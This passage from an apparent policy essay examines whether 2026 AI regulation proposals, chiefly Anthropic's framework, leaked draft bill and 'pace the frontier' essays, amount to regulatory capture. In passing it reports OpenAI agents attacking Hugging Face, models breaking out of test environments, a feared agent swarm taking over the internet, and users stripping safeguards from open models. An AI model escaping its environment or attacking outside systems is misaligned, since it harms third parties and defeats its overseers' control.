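| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $5.8 million | None |

The illustrative compliance cost used for the state laws, $5 million a year for a large developer, is 1 percent of the cost of training Grok 4, so capital is by far the larger barrier at the frontier. The same $5 million would nearly double the cost of Kimi K2.5. The critics were right that a fixed cost could badly hurt cheap open models, but it hasn't, because the thresholds exempt those models from all but a few light European duties.

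The open models in the table all fall just under Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, though probably not mainly because developers are avoiding it. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for its R1 update of May 2025, before the European duties applied, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

Kimi K2.5 also matched Grok 4's score six months later with about a ninetieth of the computation. Luke Sernau had predicted in a leaked Google memo that catching up would become much cheaper. Some of the saving may come from distillation, or training on another model's outputs, in which case Kimi K2.5 relied partly on computation that closed developers paid for.

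### Did open models grow because nobody licensed them?

Open models flourished after 2023, although the best models are still closed. Critics of licensing could credit this to the success of their campaign, but the record only partly supports that explanation.

A licence requirement that applied above 10^26 operations, the threshold American legislators usually chose, would have covered none of the open models in the table, while one based on ability would have covered them all. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework named GPT-4 as an example of what it would license, and gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 all score well above GPT-4. The critics have a good case here, because under that framework an American start-up would have needed a licence to develop a model like K2.5, even though training it may have cost only about $6 million.

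But the strongest developers of open models are Chinese, and American licensing could not have stopped them from publishing, though it could have stopped American companies from hosting or using their models. Airbnb, for example, runs Chinese models through American providers. The absence of licensing helps explain why Chinese models spread so far in the United States.

Freedom from licensing alone does not explain the success of Chinese open models, because American developers had the same freedom and far more chips. Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open model that can compete on price and performance. It credits China's success to state investment funds, subsidised computing and what it considers stolen capabilities. The committee's Republican chairman has a political interest in that explanation, but Beijing has openly directed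 the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. That support could disappear. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

Capture requires harm to the public, so the success of open models also doesn't prove that restricting them would have been capture. The committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars. A rule that delayed its release might have benefited both incumbents and the public.

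### A licence for computing power

One American licensing rule now heavily affects open-weight developers. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only at certain chokepoints, such as computing power.

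The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which comes to roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 of these chips. Running at full speed, they would take 90 days to train a model like Kimi K2.5. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, they would take more than seven months to train that model and over 50 years to train one like Grok 4.

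Moonshot rents much of its computing abroad. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with its operations expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses that access entirely. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late, but it was behind schedule before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The sources for these accounts are unnamed, and a company has reasons to blame Washington for a delay.

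The rule could help OpenAI and Anthropic, whose accusations about distillation had strengthened the case against Chinese developers, so it is the closest match in the record to the fifth step. But its origins don't fit the prediction well. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued it, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to close a gap in existing chip controls. The argument for it concerned China, not extinction, and chip controls had for years been reducing sales at Nvidia, the most powerful incumbent in hardware.

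The damage from the rule is still uncertain. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on Chinese chips. Some data-centre operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the bureau will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

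## The 2026 proposals for licensed evaluators, blocking powers and a coordinated slowdown

Government security officials wrote the November chip rule, but AI companies also asked Washington for new restrictions in 2026. Anthropic went furthest. Between June and the end of November, it proposed compulsory outside testing, a government power to block models, and legal permission for rivals to slow down together. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, but they are the closest any incumbent has come to making the request that critics expected in 2023, and they have revived the accusation of regulatory capture.

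### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had backed transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. The unusual hacking skills of the Mythos model convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

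A qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

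In 2023 Amodei asked Congress to mandate tests for all models, but the framework is narrower. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory developing such models that spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing would therefore have to comply, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it in its lowest tier. Though not small, such a laboratory is the kind of challenger that could overtake the leaders.

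The framework would also require developers of advanced models to protect their weights. SB 53 limits that duty to unreleased weights, but Amodei's list of elements does not, and without such a limit an open-weight developer could not comply.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was much weaker than the essay on the power to block a model.

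BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill that would restrict when the government could stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would assess companies periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

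Anthropic had reason to want a judge between itself and the administration. Commerce had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and the administration had banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write rules and much less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, since a president who disliked a company could easily abuse them.

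Other safety advocates were harsher. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in his newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it wanted enforcement against everyone. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

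In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, disputed Hashim's point about existing powers, saying the draft would leave export controls and other national security authorities in place. That is hard to reconcile with a clause forbidding every other agency to halt a model, and the wording would determine whether Commerce could send another letter like the one about Fable. Cimino said the casualty and damage thresholds came directly from California law. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and would require companies to report when a model broke out of its test environment into outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, but a judge could not have stopped the agents without evidence that something far worse was imminent.

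Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after the backlash (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised to give states clearer room to set standards for evaluators, and said the company was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires whichever evaluator is most lenient.

Anthropic's draft created almost no power to write rules, and it would have replaced stricter state laws. A firm that hoped to use a regulator against its rivals would have wanted an agency with broad power to do so, so the draft is closer to weak-rule capture than to the 2023 prediction.

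However, the conservative blog Hot Air carries the claim that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. Such a model costs roughly $10 million to train. If the bill kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, the lower threshold would change little, since a company training one $10 million model would normally meet neither. Without those tests, the bill would cover many more start-ups than any state law does. Amodei had already written, in an essay of 30 November, that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", which leaves some room for rules that also cover smaller companies.

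### Two essays on slowing down

Amodei's other proposals appeared in essays, without bill text. In September he said he was alarmed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same flaws could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) pointed out that he did not explain how he had arrived at that estimate.

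His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that either company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

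On 30 November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the essay's terms, under which government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a commercial release, internal use or even training. Hot Air's summary adds that an agency would set capability thresholds, with safety requirements for each, and could stop a model that crossed a threshold without meeting its requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

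This meets the strict test for licensing because a developer whose model is above a threshold could not lawfully proceed until officials were satisfied. The October draft would have let a company go ahead unless a judge intervened. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was also asking for a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards and leave companies' liability for harm intact, whereas his company's draft would have overridden state rules.

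The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a rule like this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Lifland thinks it would delay the same milestone by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but in Lifland's model it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

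Bullock agreed with much of the November essay but did not believe that Anthropic would lobby for it. In a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he wrote that the company had promoted exactly one federal bill, and that the bill attempted none of what the essay described. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would let states go further, should give Anthropic an early chance to prove him wrong.

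Common Dreams found the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI vaguer than Amodei's, which makes their effect on smaller rivals harder to judge. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules three days before the September essay. In the summer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency that would also promote competition, a duty that none of the companies has offered to accept.

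| Proposal | Who is covered | What it would cost | Who picks the evaluator | Could an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Framework, June | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Testing, security and incident reporting; no estimate | Unsettled: a government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises | Only if the duty to protect weights ends at release |
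| Draft bill, October | Frontier developers, reportedly above 10^25 operations | Evaluators' fees, safety plans and reports; no estimate | The company, from a Commerce register | Probably, though no court order could recall published weights |
| September essay | Frontier companies | Access for evaluators, and slower progress if companies agree on limits | The company, in Anthropic's voluntary version | Yes, as far as evaluators are concerned |
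| November essay | Frontier companies | Testing, evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Unsettled: evaluators could come from the government or from bodies it licenses | Doubtful above the capability thresholds |

Open-weight developers would face two difficulties under the November plan. Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, so if the agency counted only safeguards that survive release, it would never approve a dangerous open-weight model. Developers also could not stop others from using published weights for AI research during the waiting period. They would have to delay releasing the weights for two or three months, or the law would have to restrict users instead.

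### The cartel accusation

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, criticized Anthropic before any of these proposals existed. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that Amodei turned legitimate concerns into the most sensational headlines possible, and that there was "an agenda here". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks.

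Sacks's charge about start-ups was weak when he made it, because Anthropic had just supported SB 53, which largely spares small companies. He also had a stake in the debate, as an investor in technology companies and as an official who wanted Congress to override state AI laws. By August 2026 he had a better target in the body Hassabis proposed. He said it would answer to the government and approve models before release, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He thought the delays would let China win the AI race and end in "pure regulatory capture". Delays would also hurt the leading companies, since they release the most models.

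The argument has also spread beyond venture capital. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepted that Amodei might be sincere but objected that he was proposing to set the pace of a race his company was winning, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

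The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case that a coordinated slowdown would create a cartel. It argues that the leading companies spend enormous sums on training because each fears falling behind, and that an agreement to slow down would let them all cut spending without losing customers. The article compares the plan to the cartels that the federal government organised during the Depression, when the president of General Electric proposed trade associations for firms with at least 50 employees. It also argues that expensive rules would drive out newcomers, and suggests that open models may be the real target.

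Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each plan to spend $20 billion on training next year. If all four slow down by three months, each postpones $5 billion of spending and none loses customers to a rival with a better model. If only one slows down, it postpones the same $5 billion but may lose its customers. Each company therefore has an incentive to want the others bound before it slows down. A sincere executive who feared a catastrophe would want the same thing, so the example can't settle the question of motive.

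Antitrust law is an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products looks much like one to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Anthropic had already asked regulators what safety cooperation they would allow, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

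*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) recounts that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" in September, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down, in a complaint based on such public statements. The consumers will have to show that there was an agreement, because a company that slows down on its own does not break antitrust law.

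Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The answer depends on what the exemption would cover. Amodei has spoken of "certain kinds of safety conversations", which could mean comparing test methods or warning one another about an attack. Miller describes it as a request to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Rivals can share test methods without harming customers, but an agreement on when to launch would remove much of the competition between them.

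Amodei would also tighten the rules on foreign competitors. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that he wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese developers' remote access to data centres and act more firmly against distillation. A slowdown in the US would normally help the closest competitors, many of which are Chinese open-weight developers. Combined with the export controls, it would protect the leading American companies from rivals at home and abroad. Amodei's stated reason is that a longer lead over China would give American companies time to be careful, which is coherent whether or not the policy would also be profitable for them.

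### The evaluators' links to Anthropic

The American Conservative adds that the evaluators have ties to Amodei. In September he named METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, as an example of a suitable evaluator. The magazine writes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It adds that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

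Karnofsky's job and marriage are public knowledge, and he had left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. The grant to METR and the price of Accenture's contract are less certain, because the magazine reporting them opposes the plan. The organisations' own accounts would be better evidence. Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' circle directly control the institutions that would do the auditing. It concedes that the auditors are legally separate, and gives no example of one that treated Anthropic leniently or a rival harshly.

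If the magazine is right, the problem with METR would be personal ties without payment, while Accenture would have the usual conflict of interest of an auditor paid by the company it inspects. An evaluator dependent on Anthropic could harm competitors only if it also inspected them. Under the October draft each company would choose its own evaluator, so evaluators with ties to Anthropic could not inspect OpenAI unless OpenAI hired them. The danger under that draft is that evaluators would be lenient toward the companies that hire them. If the government assigned evaluators instead, companies could no longer choose lenient ones, but a small circle of people who know one another might end up judging the whole industry.

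Accenture's reported fee also gives an idea of cost, at $200 million a year, or forty times the illustrative $5 million used earlier for the state laws. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on such a fee, and one that had just reached $500 million would spend 40 percent. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, and no proposal requires anyone to spend what Anthropic spends. But if an agency treated Anthropic's arrangement as the standard, companies just above the threshold would have great difficulty paying for it.

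### What Anthropic's defenders can answer

The thresholds are the most direct reply to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that trains no frontier model would have no obligations under any of these plans. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules that apply only to the leaders let the leaders write them and shut out later competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. He is right that a start-up exempt today would have to meet those rules if it caught up, but until then it could compete without paying to comply.

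A limit at the frontier also slows the leaders before anyone else. If a rule delayed the leaders by two months and open developers kept their pace, their lag, which Epoch AI measured at about four months, would halve. Open developers would probably slow somewhat too, since some of them train on the answers of the leaders' models. Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is better evidence than an essay because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus. The article also notes that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the dates of its training delay.

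Il Foglio argues that licensed evaluators would raise rivals' costs, because a constraint Anthropic has accepted voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. But imposing it on everyone would, by itself, only remove Anthropic's disadvantage. For Anthropic to gain an advantage, compliance would have to cost its rivals more, which could happen if the law copied procedures Anthropic already had in place.

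Safety advocates had called the October draft too weak, a complaint that fits poorly with the claim that it would protect incumbents from competition. Some make the same complaint about the November essay. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think regulators cannot yet reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. They warn of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their colleague Lifland supports compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models, but also wants direct caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would burden the incumbents much more.

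### Wording that would make a moat

The compute threshold will need revenue and spending tests alongside it. If a law drops those tests, or sets them at fixed dollar amounts that inflation and cheaper computing erode, it will gradually expand to cover companies far behind the leaders.

Testing would be a barrier if a company had to wait for approval and the law set no deadline. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If an approved evaluator could examine one model a month, those four would keep it busy until mid-February. A newcomer that expected to make $10 million after development costs, but spent $2 million a month on staff and rented computers while it waited, would lose all of that profit in five months. Google could keep selling its older models. A rule that let companies release a model if the evaluator had not objected within, for example, 30 days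 would remove most of this danger, but it would also let through models that nobody had finished testing.

The waiting period needs a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". If lawmakers compare a model with the best in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and the others can catch up. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, a trailing company that makes a big jump must wait too, which tends to keep the companies in the same order.

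An antitrust exemption would do the most damage if it covered launch dates, prices or the choice of who may join, or if it had no expiry date. Companies could hold the safety conversations Amodei describes under published terms, have government lawyers present, and let any developer above the threshold attend. If the leading companies objected to those conditions, that would be a good reason to suspect that they were forming the cartel their critics describe.

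## Other explanations of the record

No government has enacted the licensing that critics predicted in 2023, and Anthropic's 2026 proposals for something close to it have not become law. Some researchers think AI companies did capture policy, but by keeping the rules weak. Others think the executives' warnings were sincere, or that the accusation of capture is itself a lobbying tactic. The critics can also claim that they prevented licensing by predicting it. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a sincere executive can still lobby for a weak law.

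### Did the companies keep the rules weak?

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people: two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four Europeans. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten mentioned industry influence over academics.

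Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One thought AI companies were not yet seeking protection from rivals because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies to the largest of them. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still true at the frontier. A former congressional staffer came closest to the 2023 prediction, suggesting that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them while the large companies bear no extra cost. This fairly describes SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory after the major developers had written theirs.

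The interviews record what informed people feared before any American state had passed a frontier safety law. Wei and colleagues chose their experts partly by referral and convenience, and they left out the ways industry influence might help the public.

Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made a much stronger claim in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, that capture is now an emergency. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws, hyping technology and complaining of unfair treatment. The team then counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, it also found arguments that it thought companies or governments were using to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts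 to red tape.

The count depends heavily on how the team chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters stories about AI policy from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles but in 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The labels were also hard to apply. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

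A bigger problem is what counts as an instance. If a company allegedly breaks copyright law, Birhane and colleagues record a mechanism of capture even if no official has changed or relaxed a rule. Wei and colleagues would require a bad policy outcome that the company had brought about. None of the 27 mechanisms specifically describes a company seeking strict rules to keep out rivals, although "lobbying" is broad enough to include it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether capture usually took the form of strict or weak rules. Birhane and colleagues say they are not measuring how much capture occurs. In a University of Edinburgh press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team adds that it cannot show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence.

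Some of the cases are more persuasive than the total. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts of the European code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker until its human rights protections were optional. Both research teams discuss Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in Mistral. Two of Wei's interviewees said he then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Mistral was a start-up, so newcomers as well as incumbents can seek weak rules.

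The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues more simply that companies endorsed oversight in general, but much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which covered only a narrow class of models. The lobbying record supports this, although Anthropic is a partial exception.

### Safety language as a way to avoid rules

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) looked at a less obvious route to weak rules, distinguishing technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it influence future ones. They took their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to get around copyright law.

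Encryption can serve the first purpose. A messaging service that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy, and it also saves money because it has nothing to hand over when a regulator demands those messages. Safety evaluations can serve the second purpose. In 2023 OpenAI urged American officials to focus on developing "nascent" methods of evaluating AI. In 2024 Dario Amodei, responding to SB 1047, cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early. Yew and Judge argue that this kind of language shifts attention from binding law to voluntary commitments in which the companies are the technical authorities.

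Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, and they do not identify a legislator who wrote a weaker law because of those techniques. The science of evaluation was young in 2024, so Amodei's advice could have been both convenient and correct. A better test is whether a company changes its advice as the science improves. Anthropic changed its advice in June 2026, when it asked for compulsory testing, though its October draft bill would have given officials little power to write rules. Yew and Judge also did not expect the voluntary commitments to become legal duties, as they did in California, which can now fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan.

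### What companies tell regulators in writing

Companies know far more than officials do about their own models. Dickinson lists this as one reason AI is especially prone to capture, along with the speed of the technology and the concentration of resources in a few firms. If companies use this knowledge to overwhelm regulators, signs of it might appear in the public comments that American agencies collect on proposed rules.

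*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources that different types of commenters cited in 2,664 comments to ten federal agencies, submitted in 40 consultations related to AI. Adjusting for length, it finds that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

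Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in its comments alone. They add that businesses cited little evidence, which is at odds with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based" policy. But they did not record which policies the comments favoured or whether agencies adopted them. Earlier research they review found that business comments have a disproportionate influence on final rules, so a company may not need many citations to influence a rule. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave no public comment to count.

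### Weak rules without capture

Governments also have their own reasons for weak rules. Abiri describes the main one, fear of a foreign rival. Companies encourage this fear, but officials in Washington and Beijing would worry about each other anyway. If they would have weakened the rules without any lobbying, the result is bad policy but not regulatory capture.

The best evidence of weak-rule capture would be a company privately asking for changes to a law, lawmakers making those changes, and the public ending up worse off as a result. OpenAI's 2022 request to the European Commission comes close, since the European Parliament later approved something similar. But other companies had also lobbied for lighter duties, and nobody has shown that the original "high risk" label would have served Europeans better. Weak-rule capture fits the companies' lobbying much better than entry-barrier capture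 does, but it is harder to prove that the lobbying decided the outcome.

Weak rules can also create barriers to entry. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that Europe's plan to relax its data rules for AI training would favour dominant companies, because small firms would struggle to document what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard while large ones could process sensitive data at scale. If so, a vague and permissive rule could protect incumbents as effectively as a strict one, because only they could bear the legal risk of interpreting it.

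### Were the warnings sincere?

Several of the people whom critics accused in 2023 had been saying similar things for years. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called for governments to regulate its development. In January 2020, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that private regulators should compete to oversee AI companies. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then at OpenAI, which did not yet sell access to its models.

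Clark and Gillian Hadfield developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (April 2023). A government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. They warned that these regulators, which would sell services to the companies, might help them cheat, and called for well-funded government oversight. Clark, who was later accused of seeking capture, had therefore discussed the danger in print two months before Marc Andreessen's essay. Anthropic's 2026 plan for authorised private testers closely resembles Clark's idea from 2020.

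This history rules out the crudest version of the accusation, that executives invented the danger in 2023 to stop open-source rivals. They may still have used an old belief when it became profitable. Some also had commercial interests in the early years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI's founders expected to build something valuable.

Some people with less to gain gave the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. The R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, treats AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" of Bruce Yandle's theory, though it also accuses them of stoking public fears. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans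 rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. The poll asked about risks in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of jobs or fraud rather than extinction.

Independent warnings make the danger more credible, but they don't show what Altman or Amodei privately believed. Actions that cost money are better evidence of that than speeches. Suppose a reader initially thinks an executive is as likely to be sincere as purely self-interested. If 80 percent of sincere executives would issue a public warning, and 60 percent of self-interested ones would too because alarm helps sales, a warning raises the chance that this executive is sincere only from 50 to 57 percent. If 30 percent of sincere executives but only 5 percent of self-interested ones would take an action that costs them money, seeing that action raises the chance from 50 to 86 percent. These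 figures are invented, but they illustrate why a profitable warning should change our minds very little.

Anthropic has taken some steps that look costly. It postponed a training run in 2026, though outsiders cannot verify the dates, and withheld its Mythos model from general release. It also lost Pentagon business in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and on 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked that designation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but the principle concerned matters such as autonomous weapons, and standing up to the government may have won it customers elsewhere.

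In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A cynic would say that it dropped the pledge when keeping it became expensive. Amodei could answer that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue, which is also his argument for rules that bind every company.

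### Alarm as marketing

A warning that a product could transform or destroy the world also implies to investors that the product is powerful. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, makes this argument about Anthropic's stock-market listing, which he says valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. He describes the listing as the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fears about AI and shape regulation in Anthropic's favour. He thinks open-weight models are the company's "worst nightmare" because its business depends on keeping its own models closed and expensive.

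The listing gives Amodei and his colleagues an enormous financial interest in how governments regulate AI, so their proposals deserve closer scrutiny than readers gave them in 2023. But it is weak evidence that the warnings were a sales technique, because investors also pay for revenue and growth, and no one has measured how much alarm added to the price. Alarm can also hurt the company that raises it. Anthropic had done more than any other company to persuade officials that its own strongest models might be dangerous, and in June 2026 the government forced it to withdraw two of them for 18 days.

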